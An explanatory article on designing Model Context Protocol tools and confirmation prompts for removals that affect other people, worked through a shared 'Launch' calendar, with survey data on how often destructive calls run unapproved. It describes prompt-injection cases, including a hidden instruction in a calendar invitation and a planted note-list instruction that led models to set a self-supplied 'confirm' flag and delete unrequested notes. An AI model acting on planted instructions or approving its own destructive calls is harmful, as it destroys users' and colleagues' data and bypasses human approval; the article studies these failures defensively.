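A company that controls both the server and the host could specify a removal's audience in `_meta`, a field for extra information in tool definitions. The March post recommends this as a way to try out an idea before proposing an annotation. A general-purpose host wouldn't recognise the company's field, so a hint for all hosts would still need to enter the standard.

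In some cases, `affectsOthersHint` would help a host reason about combinations of tools. The Model Context Protocol's post describes an attack in which researchers combined a malicious Google Calendar event description with a calendar server and a tool that runs code. Suppose an invitation from outside the company contains a hidden instruction to delete Launch. A host could detect that the session has read outside content and then require Priya's approval for every tool with `affectsOthersHint: true`.

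The hint wouldn't show harm that builds up over several calls. If Priya's assistant revokes 11 people's access one by one, the host reads the same `true` value 11 times and has to count the calls itself.

The annotation works as a hint if the host uses it to add a confirmation, because a wrong value from one server leaves the host no worse off than it is today. If the host skips a confirmation when the value is false, safety depends on that value being correct. In the post's terms, that calls for a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer or the software that runs the calls. For Launch, the server could refuse to delete a shared calendar until it had Priya's approval, whatever the annotation's value.

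The idea works fairly well, provided hosts use the annotation to add checks. Its main limitation is that each tool gets only one true-or-false value. The value would be true both for `revoke_calendar_access`, which affects one colleague, and for deleting a meeting with 40 guests. Priya would still need the server to look up who the guests are.

### Trying it out in `_meta`

A company that wanted to test the hint could publish it now. With the description and input schema left out for brevity, the deletion tool might look like this:

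```json
{
  "name": "delete_calendar_for_everyone",
  "title": "Delete calendar for everyone",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": true
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.example/affectsOthers": true
  }
}
```

The prefix before the slash prevents two organisations from using the same name for different things. The Model Context Protocol reserves some prefixes, including `mcp.dev/` and `modelcontextprotocol.io/`, so a company should use its own domain name.

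`_meta` can hold values other than true and false, so the company could instead publish a field called `com.example/reach` with the values `self`, `one_person` and `everyone`. Its host could then distinguish revoking Tom's access from deleting Launch. For a tool with a `scope` argument, the field would again have to hold the widest value, `everyone`. The trust rule for annotations should apply to this field too, because the same developer writes both.

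### The existing `audience` field means something else

The schema has an `audience` field, but it describes content such as text and images, not removals. Servers attach it to that content as part of a set of annotations separate from the tool annotations. Its only permitted values are `user` and `assistant`, and it indicates whether the content is for the person, the model or both.

Suppose the server returns the sentence "Tom no longer has access to Launch" with `audience` set to `["user"]`. The field indicates to the host that the sentence is meant for Priya. It can't refer to Tom, the affected person, and a client shouldn't take `["user"]` to mean that the removal affected only Priya. The server could still use the field to mark a warning for Priya, as long as the warning itself names the affected people.

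## How can a confirmation prompt list the people affected?

If Priya's assistant is about to delete Launch when she only wants to hide it, "Are you sure?" won't help her notice. She needs to see which operation the assistant has chosen, who else it affects, what they lose, whether anyone can reverse it, and which narrower operation might do instead. A prompt with all of that can still be short:

> Delete the calendar "Launch" for everyone? 11 other people will lose it and all its events: Tom, Mei, Sam and 8 more members of the Launch Team group. Nobody can restore it. You can hide it instead to clear it from your own screen only.

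All 11 people lose the same thing here. If Priya deleted a folder instead, Tom might lose a budget while Mei lost both the budget and a contract. The prompt should therefore group people by what they lose. The last line matters because without it, Priya would have to choose between deleting the calendar and keeping a crowded screen.

### What existing dialogs show

WhatsApp's delete options, "Delete for me" and "Delete for everyone", include the audience in their labels. They don't list names or the number of people affected, which hardly matters in a chat between two people but could matter in a group of 200.

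An organiser who deletes a meeting on Google Calendar's website sees a prompt to choose whether to email the guests. This at least reminds the organiser that there are guests. But someone who chooses not to send the email might think the meeting will stay on the guests' calendars. `sendUpdates` can be misread in the same way.

Other services make the user type a name. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), GitHub can have the user type a repository's name before an agent deletes it. Yandex does something similar for calendars. Typing "Launch" would help Priya notice that her assistant had picked the wrong calendar, but she could type it correctly without thinking of her 11 colleagues.

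None of these dialogs lists the people affected. A person who deletes a meeting by hand has often just seen its guest list, so a vague reminder may be enough. Priya has only typed a sentence to her assistant, so the prompt may be the only place where she sees who shares Launch.

### Computing the list for Launch

Suppose Priya has shared Launch directly with three people, Tom, Mei and Sam, and also with the Launch Team group, which has nine members. Tom is in the group too. The server reads the calendar's access rules, looks up the group's members in the company directory, and combines the two lists. If D is the set of people with rules of their own and G is the set of group members, deletion affects

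A = (D ∪ G) \ {Priya}

|A| = 3 + 9 − 1 = 11

Adding the two lists would count Tom twice, so the server should remove duplicates. It should compare account identifiers rather than email addresses, because one person can have several addresses. If a group contains other groups, the server also has to look up their members, and keep track of the groups it has visited in case two of them contain each other.

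Revoking access needs a different calculation, because a person may have access through more than one rule. If m(r) is the set of people covered by rule r, the people who lose all access when Priya deletes that rule are

L(r) = m(r) \ ⋃ m(r′), taken over every other rule r′

Deleting the group's rule would cause eight people to lose access to Launch, since Tom still has his own rule. Deleting Tom's own rule would not remove anyone's access, but if that rule made him an `owner` and the group can only view events, he could no longer manage sharing. He counts as affected because his rights change, and the prompt should tell Priya that he can still see the calendar.

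### People the server can't list

A complete list isn't always possible. If anyone with a link can open a file, the service has no complete record of who has the link. A log of recent visitors would miss a person who saved the link for later. In such cases, the prompt should give the information the service has, such as "5 named people and anyone who has the link".

Files can also inherit access from the folder that contains them. A budget may have no sharing rules of its own but still be open to everyone with access to the folder, so the server has to include the rules of every parent folder. If Tom's access comes from the folder, the server can't revoke it by changing the budget's own rules. It should report this to Priya rather than remove Tom from the whole folder.

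Some organisations hide the members of a group. If the server uses Priya's credentials and the directory refuses the lookup, the prompt should name the group and describe its size as unknown. A server with broader credentials might read the names, but it shouldn't show Priya members she couldn't look up herself. Otherwise, anyone who shared a calendar with a group whose members are hidden could see who they are by starting a deletion and then cancelling it.

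The prompt should mark people outside the company, because Priya may not know that a client or supplier uses the calendar. It also shouldn't state that every meeting will disappear from those people's own calendars.

For a calendar with 400 subscribers, the server could start with the total, then mention outside guests and people who manage the calendar, then give a few other names. Priya would learn very little from the first five names in alphabetical order. People often choose their own display names, and one like "nobody else" could make the prompt misleading, so the server should show the email address beside any name that Priya might misread.

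### Why the host's own prompt may show only an identifier

The host can put a question to Priya before it forwards a call. However, it usually has only the tool's name, its description and annotations, and the arguments the model wrote. For `delete_calendar_for_everyone`, the only argument is `calendar_id`, so Priya might see this:

```json
{ "calendar_id": "launch-calendar-id" }
```

The tool's name shows that the deletion affects everyone, but "everyone" could mean two people or 400. A real identifier might not contain the word "Launch". The host could search earlier results for the calendar's name, but a general-purpose host has no rule for finding it, and the list of subscribers may never have passed through the host.

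The names in the prompt should come from the server, which can read them from the calendar service. The model could add an explanation, but if the model is wrong about what the tool does, its explanation will probably contain the same mistake.

### Three ways to get the names to Priya

The developer could add a read-only tool, `preview_calendar_removal`, that lists the people affected. The model would call it, show Priya the result, and delete the calendar only if she agreed. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a preview as one option for a destructive tool that needs confirmation. A preview works with almost any host, but nothing forces the model to request it, pass on all the names or wait for Priya's answer.

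The list can also change after the preview. This problem is called *time-of-check to time-of-use* in computer security, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in agents. An agent reads the state of something, such as a calendar, and later acts as if it hadn't changed. If Priya adds a client to Launch after the preview, her agreement doesn't cover that client.

A second remedy is to include the names in the deletion call. `delete_calendar_for_everyone` would require an `expected_people` argument, and the server would reject the call if that list differed from the current one. If the host shows Priya the call's arguments, she will see the 11 addresses in its ordinary prompt.

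But the model writes that argument. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check on infrastructure tasks, such as deleting files and revoking roles. Each request had to include the version number the model had seen for the object, and the system refused the request if the object had since changed. When the models supplied the number, 4.9% of decisions still led to an unsafe change. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and some of its guesses happened to match the new version. When the software recorded the number instead, there were no unsafe changes.

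A model is less likely to guess 11 addresses than the next version number, but it could copy them from an error message. If the server rejects an outdated list and returns the correct one, the model can repeat the call without telling Priya that anything has changed. The error should give only the number of people added or removed, and the model should have to run the preview again. Even then, Priya sees the names only if the model or the host shows them to her.

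The third remedy is *elicitation*, in which the server sends a question for the host to show the user. The server writes the question from the current access list, and Priya's answer goes back to the server without the model having to write it.

| | Preview | Expected people in the call | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Priya see the names? | In the model's message | In the host's prompt, if there is one | In a question written by the server |
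| Can the model delete Launch without her seeing them? | Yes | Yes, if the host doesn't prompt | No, if the host puts the question to her |
| Does a changed list stop the deletion? | No | Yes | Only if the server checks the list again |
| Does the host need to support elicitation? | No | No | Yes |

A developer can combine a preview with elicitation. The preview helps the assistant discuss the choice with Priya, and elicitation makes the deletion wait for her answer. Neither is necessary for hiding a calendar.

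### Elicitation for the Launch calendar

Until this year, a server that needed an answer sent the client a separate request while the original call stayed open. This was awkward for services that spread requests over many machines. In the announcement of the Model Context Protocol's July revision, the database company Supabase said it had wanted elicitation but couldn't easily add it because its server kept no state between requests.

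The current revision replaces this with *multi round-trip requests*. The server ends the first call by returning a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Before sending a question, the server has to check that the client can handle one. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a client that supports elicitation declares this in the metadata of every request.

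Suppose Priya's assistant calls `delete_calendar_for_everyone`. The server computes the list and returns:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_removal": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Delete Launch for everyone? 11 other people will lose it and all its events: Tom, Mei, Sam and 8 more members of Launch Team. Nobody can restore it.",
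          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "choice": {
                "type": "string",
                "title": "What should happen to Launch?",
                "oneOf": [
                  { "const": "hide", "title": "Hide it from my screen only" },
                  { "const": "delete", "title": "Delete it for me and 11 others" }
                ]
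              }
            },
            "required": ["choice"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "sealed-by-the-server"
  }
}
```

The value `input_required` means the call hasn't finished. The client displays the form, shows which server sent it, and lets Priya decline or cancel. The schema has no default because clients that support defaults should fill them in, and Priya might then find "delete" already selected.

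The specification allows only flat forms with simple fields, so the server has to fit the names into the message. It also discourages clickable links in a form, such as "see all 400 people". For a long list, the server can use *URL mode*, which sends the user to a web page. The page's address must not contain personal information or give access by itself, so Priya would have to sign in to see the names.

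Priya's answer contains one of three actions. `accept` means that she submitted the form, `decline` that she refused, and `cancel` that she closed it without choosing. If she chooses to delete, the client repeats the original call under a new `id`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_calendar_for_everyone",
    "arguments": { "calendar_id": "launch-calendar-id" },
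    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_removal": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "choice": "delete" }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "sealed-by-the-server"
  }
}
```

(Both calls also need the usual metadata, left out here.)

The server must check `choice` as well as `action`, because the action is still `accept` if Priya selects "Hide it from my screen only" and submits the form. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives a shorter example with the question "Delete 3 files?" and a true-or-false field called `confirmed`. A user could also submit that form with `confirmed` set to false.

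If Priya chooses to hide Launch, the server should return a normal result stating that it deleted nothing and that she wants to hide the calendar. The model can then call `hide_calendar_for_me`. This takes one more call, but it means `delete_calendar_for_everyone` only deletes calendars. After `decline` or `cancel`, the server also leaves Launch unchanged, and it should tell the model not to try another way of deleting it.

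Developers who copy sample code could end up repeating a question the user has already declined. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide to the protocol's Python library, includes a tool that prompts the user to choose where to create a database. Its code repeats the question whenever the answer has no content, and a refusal usually has none. If a deletion tool used the same code, Priya would say no and immediately see the same question again. By default, the library's client stops after 10 rounds.

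In URL mode, `accept` means only that Priya agreed to open the page. The server has to check its own records to see whether she then approved the deletion.

### Tying the answer to the question

The server might not keep any data between the two calls. It can put what it needs for the second call into `requestState`, a string that the client is supposed to return unchanged. But a faulty or malicious client could alter that string. In Körbächer's example, the state contains a step number and a list of files. A client that changes the step from 1 to 2 can skip the confirmation, and one that changes the list can make the server delete other files.

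Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to protect any state that affects access or the server's behavior from tampering. A server can attach a code that only someone with its secret key could have computed, or use encryption that reveals tampering. The specification also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a *digest* of the request, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the request changes.

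For Launch, the protected state could contain:

```json
{
  "user": "priya-account-id",
  "expires_at": "10:05",
  "request_digest": "digest of the tool name and calendar_id",
  "people_digest": "digest of the 11 account identifiers",
  "nonce": "a random value"
}
```

The user's identity prevents Tom from using an approval that the server requested from Priya, and the expiry prevents anyone from using it next week. The request digest prevents a client from attaching her approval for Launch to a call that deletes another calendar.

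The `people_digest` is an addition for this example and isn't part of the specification. The server sorts the account identifiers, so that their order doesn't matter, and computes

h = H(sort(A))

where H is the function that produces the digest. When the call comes back, the server looks up the current list A′ and computes h′ in the same way. If h′ ≠ h, it doesn't delete anything. It sends Priya a new question, which could begin "Since you answered, one person has joined Launch: client@example.org."

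Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that repeating the question after any change to the calendar, though a simpler design, would interrupt Priya too often. They tested changes that left an action just as safe as before, such as an update to an audit record. A check on the object's version blocked 80% of the actions that followed such changes, while a check on the specific facts that made the action safe blocked none. By that logic, the tool should ask again when Launch gains a subscriber, but not when a colleague adds an event.

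Checking only specific facts can also miss hazards. When the researchers tried five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, the check missed all five. The people digest likewise detects only a changed audience. If someone adds the only copy of the launch budget to an event while Priya is reading the prompt, the digest stays the same. If the server can't see who belongs to a group, it can include the group's identifier in the digest, but the digest won't change when someone joins.

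The digest also can't show who joined or left. If Sam leaves Launch and nobody joins, Priya has already agreed to a deletion that affects more people than the current one, so a second question seems unnecessary. The server needs the old list to recognise that A′ is a subset of A, and also to name the client in the new question. It can store the list or put it in `requestState`, encrypted because Körbächer warns that applications may copy the state into their logs. For a large group whose members change constantly, the server should stop asking after a few rounds and refuse the deletion.

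Someone could still join between the second check and the deletion. Zheng and colleagues closed this gap by checking the conditions and making the change in a single database operation. A separate calendar server can't do that when the group list and the calendar are in different systems and Google's deletion call accepts only a calendar identifier. The second check shortens the gap from however long Priya takes to answer to perhaps a second.

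### Why an approval needs a separate check for single use

All the checks so far would pass if a client sent the same approval twice within five minutes. Repeating a deletion usually does no harm, because the calendar is already gone, but repeating a revocation can. Suppose Priya revokes Tom's access at 10:00, realises that his contract runs until Friday, and shares Launch with him again at 10:02. If the client repeats the approved call at 10:04, the user, the request and the list of affected people still match, so Tom loses access again.

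The specification warns that these measures don't guarantee single use. Nothing inside `requestState` can, because both copies are identical, so the server needs its own record. Before it acts, it can add the state's random value, or *nonce*, to a table that accepts each value only once. A second call with the same state then fails because its nonce is already in the table. All the machines that run the server must share this table, or two of them could accept the same approval. The server can delete each entry after the approval expires.

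A repeated call may come from a client that never received the first answer rather than from an attacker. The server should store the outcome with the nonce and return it for repeated calls.

### If the host can't ask

Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced on 24 November that elicitation was generally available in Claude. Supabase, Railway and GitHub already use it, according to Diario TI's news article *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*. But a question built into an MCP server protects only the calls that go through that server, and the agent in the PocketOS incident called Railway's API instead.

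Many hosts still can't relay such questions. The specification prohibits a server from sending a question the client doesn't support, but Yao and colleagues point out that it has no rule for whether the server should then proceed or refuse. They describe a database server that normally asks before dropping a database but drops it without asking if the host lacks elicitation, a behavior known as *failing open*.

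If the client can't show the confirmation prompt, the server should refuse any deletion that affects other people, which is called *failing closed*. It could answer: "Nothing has changed. This application can't show Priya the confirmation she needs. She can delete Launch on the Google Calendar website, or you can hide it from her screen." The server should also refuse if the client uses an older protocol revision without the `input_required` result and the server can't ask by the older method.

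If the server refuses, it may block a removal that Priya has already approved, because it can't see her answer to the host. Yao and colleagues suggest a new capability that would let a host declare that it obtains human approval. This would avoid some needless refusals, but Priya can't give informed approval if the host shows her only a calendar ID. For shared objects, the host would also need to declare that it had shown her the people affected. Under the schedule that Delimarsky and Soria Parra describe, a proposal for such a change would have to be final about two and a half months before a release, which means mid-January for the March revision.

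Some servers fall back on an argument such as `confirm: true` when they can't prompt the user. This is a *model-settable confirmation*, which the model can supply without consulting anyone. Yao and colleagues tested it with a tool for deleting notes. The user asked the agent to delete one note, and the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. Even when that instruction didn't mention the flag, models set `confirm` to true and deleted the second note in 127 of 169 attempts. They could find the flag in the tool's schema and its refusal message.

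The flag would not correct an honest misunderstanding either. If the model wrongly infers that Priya wants to delete Launch, it will also infer that she would confirm. A flag might make a careful model pause, but it adds no information about what she wants.

Elicitation can fail in the same way if the client answers for the user. The sample client in the Python guide automatically accepts the request and fills in a region, which is fine for a demonstration. If a developer left similar code in a real application, the server would receive what looked like Priya's approval. If the host can't be trusted, the server could use its own approval page, where Priya signs in and answers directly.

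### Whose agreement counts

Hiding or leaving Launch affects only Priya, so nobody else has to agree. The service also allows her to act alone for revocation and deletion, but her team should decide whether she does. A prompt that names 11 people may lead her to ask them.

Research on *multiparty access control* deals with content, often photos on social networks, that matters to several people but that only one of them formally controls. Hu, Ahn and Jorgensen (2013), in *Multiparty Access Control for Online Social Networks*, argue that people other than an item's owner, including those who contributed it or appear in it, should have a say over who sees it. They consider several ways to settle disagreements, such as letting the owner decide, requiring everyone to agree, or following the majority.

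None of these rules suits Launch in every case. If everyone had to agree, one colleague on a long holiday could block the deletion of an abandoned calendar. A majority could delete a calendar that the other four people use every day. Google now lets the owner decide. *Collective Privacy Management in Social Networks* (Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci, 2009) proposes a kind of auction that encourages people to state honestly how much they care about a decision. This would take account of the four daily users, but it seems like a lot of work to tidy up a calendar.

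The research also mostly concerns who may see something, which people can usually change later, whereas nobody can reverse the deletion of the Launch calendar. When people disagree or don't reply, keeping the calendar is safer, and Priya loses little because she can hide it or transfer it to someone who wants it.

Priya's confirmation should therefore be enough when the others can easily get back what they lose, or when she alone had the right to grant it. If she cancels a meeting she organised, the guests need to be notified, but they don't need to approve. Revoking Tom's access after his contract ends shouldn't require his consent either, and if someone has stolen his password, a warning beforehand could help the thief. The server can notify Tom afterwards.

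Permanently deleting something that other people helped to build calls for more than a confirmation prompt. Tom manages sharing for the Launch calendar, and Mei may have entered half of its events. A company could require the server to notify them both, hide the calendar from Priya's screen immediately, and wait a week before deleting it. If either objected, Priya could transfer the calendar instead. For a calendar that nobody has changed in a year, a notice and a shorter wait might be enough.

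Elicitation can't collect answers from the people affected, because it asks only the user of the host that made the call. If Priya's assistant reported that Tom had agreed, the server couldn't verify it. Tom has to answer through his own account, perhaps on a page that shows the same list and alternatives. Since he may take days to reply, the server should store the pending request rather than rely on a `requestState` that expires in minutes, and it should look up the 11 people again before it deletes anything.

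## Do such prompts reach people, and do people read them?

A prompt that names Tom, Mei and Sam protects their calendar only if Priya's host shows it and she reads it. Yao and colleagues read the source code of MCP servers and hosts and found that, under default settings, most combinations of server and host don't require a person to approve a destructive call before it runs.

### Confirmation by the server

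Yao and colleagues took the 200 most-starred of 17,554 public repositories in MCP's official registry, and 800 at random from the rest. A program searched the code for tools that looked destructive, such as those with "delete" in their names, and the researchers sampled 366 of them. Two language models from different companies labelled each tool separately, and a third resolved the cases where their labels differed. The models classified 269 of the tools as destructive, meaning that a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

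The researchers sorted destructive tools into five tiers. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Tier | What the server does before the action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and no annotation marks the tool as destructive | 70% (43–88) |
| T1 | Nothing, but the tool has `destructiveHint: true` | 20% (6.1–44) |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% (4.4–16) |
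| T3 | Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The first two tiers together make up an estimated 90% of destructive tools (82–95), and their servers ask for no confirmation at all.

The estimate depends on weighting. For the tools that the program had flagged, the share in tier t is

p̂ₜ = Σ w꜀(N꜀/n꜀)d꜀,ₜ / Σ w꜀(N꜀/n꜀)d꜀

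Each sum runs over groups c of tools with the same provisional tier and the same part of the sample. N꜀ is the number of flagged tools in the group, and n꜀ is the number of those that the models labelled. Of the labelled tools, d꜀ were destructive and d꜀,ₜ were both destructive and in tier t. The weight w꜀ is 1 for the 200 popular repositories and about 21.7 for the 800 others, each of which stands for that many repositories in the registry. One labelled tool from the random part can therefore represent more than a hundred tools, while one from a popular repository may represent seven.

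The program also missed 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories where the researchers listed every tool. The shares in the table correct for this. Leaving out any one of the repositories with missed tools keeps the combined figure between 87% and 91%, so the 90% looks fairly solid, but the division between T0 and T1 is much less certain.

Few servers use elicitation, the protocol's built-in way for a server to ask the user a question. Among the 1,000 repositories, 19 had tools that used it by default before a destructive action. If the host couldn't relay the question, 38 of these 168 tools did not act, 100 relied instead on a flag that the model could set, and 30 went ahead anyway.

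Two people checked the labels on 60 tools and agreed with the models on the tier of 58. In all five cases where they disagreed with the models about whether a tool was destructive, the models had called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Models could easily make the same mistake with a tool that hides a calendar.

None of these figures are specific to shared objects. A tool that deletes private notes counts the same as `delete_calendar_for_everyone`, and revoking Tom's access might not count as destructive, because Priya can share the calendar with him again.

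### How many tools have annotations

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, ran servers instead of reading their code. He randomly selected 400 servers that users install as JavaScript packages and run on their own computers, and tried to start each one once. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations.

Developers seem to annotate either everything or nothing. Of the 194 servers that offered tools, 72 annotated all of them and 122 annotated none. In a separate hand-picked list of 24 well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had no annotations, so a survey of popular servers would make annotations look more common than they are.

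The 58.8% and the 70% in tier T0 measure different things. Afsar counted all tools, including those that only read data, and looked for any annotation. T0 covers only destructive tools, including some whose developers wrongly marked them as safe. Both results suggest that a host will often have to decide without help from annotations, but neither measures how accurate existing annotations are. Afsar's sample also leaves out remote servers, and a company's calendar server may well be remote.

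### Approval by the host

The host can prompt the user for approval even if the server doesn't. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts and found that 32 had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call by default. These were 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, LibreChat and n8n, and all 16 kits for building agents. Twelve of the kits let developers add an approval step, so products built with them may have one.

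Seven hosts prompted the user, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed. Qwen Code used a language model to decide, and OpenAI's Codex CLI used the tool's annotations. In the other 39 hosts, `destructiveHint: true` made no difference. It makes little difference in Codex CLI either, because Codex CLI prompts unless the annotations mark a tool as safe, so a missing annotation has much the same effect as a warning.

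According to Model Context Protocol's March post, no client displayed annotations in its approval prompts. The post also reports that, among the protocol's users, companies want more annotations, while developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer *sandboxing*, which confines an agent to an isolated environment. A sandbox can protect the files on Priya's laptop, but not Launch if the agent inside it has a credential that lets it delete her calendars from Google's servers.

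Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, used a language model to classify 1,723 open-source host applications from GitHub. Of the applications they could classify, 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. The share was similar in Yao and colleagues' smaller set of popular applications, where eight of 25 (32%) had a rule-based approval step by default.

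The two studies count slightly different things. Majeed and colleagues looked for evidence of an approval step in the code, while Yao and colleagues followed the path a call takes in a fresh installation. An application with approval switched off by default could therefore appear in the first count but not the second. The studies also conflict on at least one application, 5ire. Majeed and colleagues say it asks before each call, with the choices "always", "never" and "only once", but Yao and colleagues found no approval step by default. The application may have changed between the studies, or one of the readings may be wrong.

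Majeed and colleagues also found a cruder but much more common control, which lets the user enable or disable particular servers or tools in advance. 77.2% of applications have it. If Priya's application let her switch off individual tools, she could disable `delete_calendar_for_everyone` and keep `hide_calendar_for_me`, which would protect her even without a prompt. She couldn't do that with a single `remove_calendar` tool. But 20% of the applications had neither this control nor an approval step.

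### What happens when servers and hosts are combined

A destructive call reaches a person if either the tool's program or the host asks for approval, so Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. In 60.7% of the pairs with applications, no default setting required a person's approval. When they included the kits, the figure rose to 74.9%.

These figures are shares of pairs, not of users or deletions, so an application with a million users counts as much as one with a thousand, and a tool that nobody calls counts as much as one that runs all day. The figures also depend on which hosts are included. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the figure for applications fell to 47.5%. They coded those seven from documentation because they couldn't read the source.

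A user can also approve a removal without learning who it affects. The host prompted in 31.9% of the application pairs, but its prompt for Launch might show only an identifier. The server can look up the names, but it prompted the user in only 2.9% of the pairs. So at most about 2.9% of the pairs could have shown a list of names by default, and the study doesn't report whether any did.

Relying on the model to avoid unrequested deletions is a poor substitute for human approval. Yao and colleagues tested five inexpensive models with planted instructions, and four of them carried out unrequested deletions in about half of their runs.

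### The effect of different defaults

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if hosts or servers changed their behaviour. The figures below are for the 25 applications.

| Default | Destructive pairs that run without approval | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Pairs with a harmless flagged tool in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
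| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless annotations mark the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses if it can't ask | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Even if every host supported elicitation and relayed each request correctly, 56.7% of the pairs would still lack approval, because most servers never send such requests.

Prompting by default would do far more. In this calculation, a host asks the user about every tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive. That leaves 5.4%, which are destructive tools that carry such an annotation anyway and whose servers don't ask for confirmation. The true share is probably larger, since it rose to at least 10.6% across all hosts when the researchers added the destructive tools their program had missed.

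The drawback is many needless questions. The program flagged some tools that turned out not to be destructive, and the share of application pairs in which the user has to approve one of these tools would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

If servers always refused when they couldn't ask the user for approval, no destructive tool would run without it. But they would refuse the call in 71% of the application pairs, including some in which the user had already approved it in the host's prompt. This is a reason for servers to refuse when they can't ask only if the removal affects other people.

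### Separate tools could reduce needless prompts

Yao and colleagues didn't test separate hide and delete tools, but their figures suggest that splitting removals this way could make a cautious default more tolerable.

In a hypothetical set of 100 removals, 90 only hide a calendar and 10 affect other people. If one `remove_calendar` tool handles them all, its developer has to mark it as destructive, and a host that prompts the user unless a tool is marked as non-destructive will prompt 100 times. If the developer provides separate tools and truthfully marks the hiding tool as non-destructive, the host will prompt only 10 times, all about removals that affect someone else's access.

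This works only if "destructive" is read in the looser sense and the developer still marks the revocation tool as destructive. Otherwise the host would skip the question about Tom.

Codex CLI's rule for when to prompt can undo the benefit. It prompts before running a tool that changes something unless the annotations mark the tool as both non-destructive and closed-world. If the developer sets `openWorldHint` to true because every calendar tool reaches Google, Codex CLI will ask Priya before hiding a calendar from her own screen.

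Hosts also need a reason to trust the annotations. Yao and colleagues mention a stricter rule that skips the prompt only for read-only tools, so users would still see a prompt for destructive tools mislabeled as non-destructive. Under that rule, splitting the tools saves no prompts, because hiding a calendar changes something. A host could apply the stricter rule to unfamiliar servers and the looser one to servers that Priya's company runs.

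### What an approval shows about attention

The number of needless prompts matters because people tend to pay less attention to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence, which psychologists call *habituation*. If Priya has approved 30 harmless requests this week, she may approve the deletion of Launch before she reads the names. Yao and colleagues treat the volume of prompts as a drawback, and cite a 2013 field study of browser warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt. In their own study, they record whether a blocking decision exists, but not whether anyone reads the prompt.

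A host's log of approvals wouldn't settle the matter. Let q be the share of requests that are mistaken and r the chance that the user notices a mistaken one and refuses it. If she approves everything else, her approval rate is

1 − qr

If 2% of requests are mistaken, a user who catches every mistake approves 98% of them, and a user who reads nothing approves 100%. A high approval rate may mean that the agent is reliable, that the user isn't reading, or both. To estimate r, a company would need requests that it knows are wrong. It could plant some in a test account, for instance by having an assistant propose to delete a shared calendar when the user asked to hide it, and count how many people refuse.

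Some experiments suggest that people respond to how a dialog is designed. *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges* (Wang, Leon and colleagues, 2013) describes a test by José Carlos Brustoloni and Ricardo Villamarín-Salomón of security dialogs that held people accountable for opening email attachments. Anyone who took unjustified risks could be locked out of the program for increasing periods, and participants took significantly fewer such risks. Locking Priya out of her calendar for a wrong click would be harsh, but the prompt could hold her accountable more mildly by telling her that the 11 others will receive a notice with her name on it.

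### Showing people the audience of a Facebook post

Wang and colleagues' work on Facebook comes closer to a prompt that names the people affected. Their surveys and interviews had found that users often didn't think about who could see a post, and sometimes regretted posting when the wrong people saw it. So the researchers changed the Facebook page to show users part of a post's audience as they wrote it.

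They first tried this in the summer of 2012 in a three-week pilot, which 21 people completed. Each participant used Facebook normally for about 11 days and then with one of three added features, or *nudges*, for about 12. One showed five profile pictures, chosen at random from the people who could see the post, with a notice such as "These people and ANYONE ON THE INTERNET can see your post." Another gave users ten seconds to cancel or edit a post before Facebook published it. The third warned that other people might find the post negative or positive.

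The pictures led at least one participant to change a post's setting from "Friends" to "Friends except acquaintances", after she noticed somebody she didn't recognise. Another was surprised by how many people could see her post and said it reminded her to "clean up my friends list". Reactions to the other nudges were mixed. One participant found the delay annoying until she realised she could use it to review a post, and another ignored the warning about tone, explaining that her friends knew when she was being sarcastic.

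The pilot can't show how large the effect was. The article's introduction reports no statistically significant effect on posting, but the researchers ran no statistical tests, because the sample was small and many other things could have changed what people posted. Technical problems kept four further people from seeing the pictures. Over half of the 21 participants were students, and their average age was 24.

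The follow-up, *A field trial of privacy nudges for facebook* (2014), tested the audience reminder and the delay with 28 participants over six weeks. The researchers examined participants' interactions with the nudges, their posts and their survey answers, and concluded that reminders about the audience can prevent unintended disclosures without much burden. Participants found the delay both useful and annoying, and some considered the nudges unnecessary or intrusive. The trial supports the claim that a reminder can help some people, but its sample is too small for a reliable estimate of how often.

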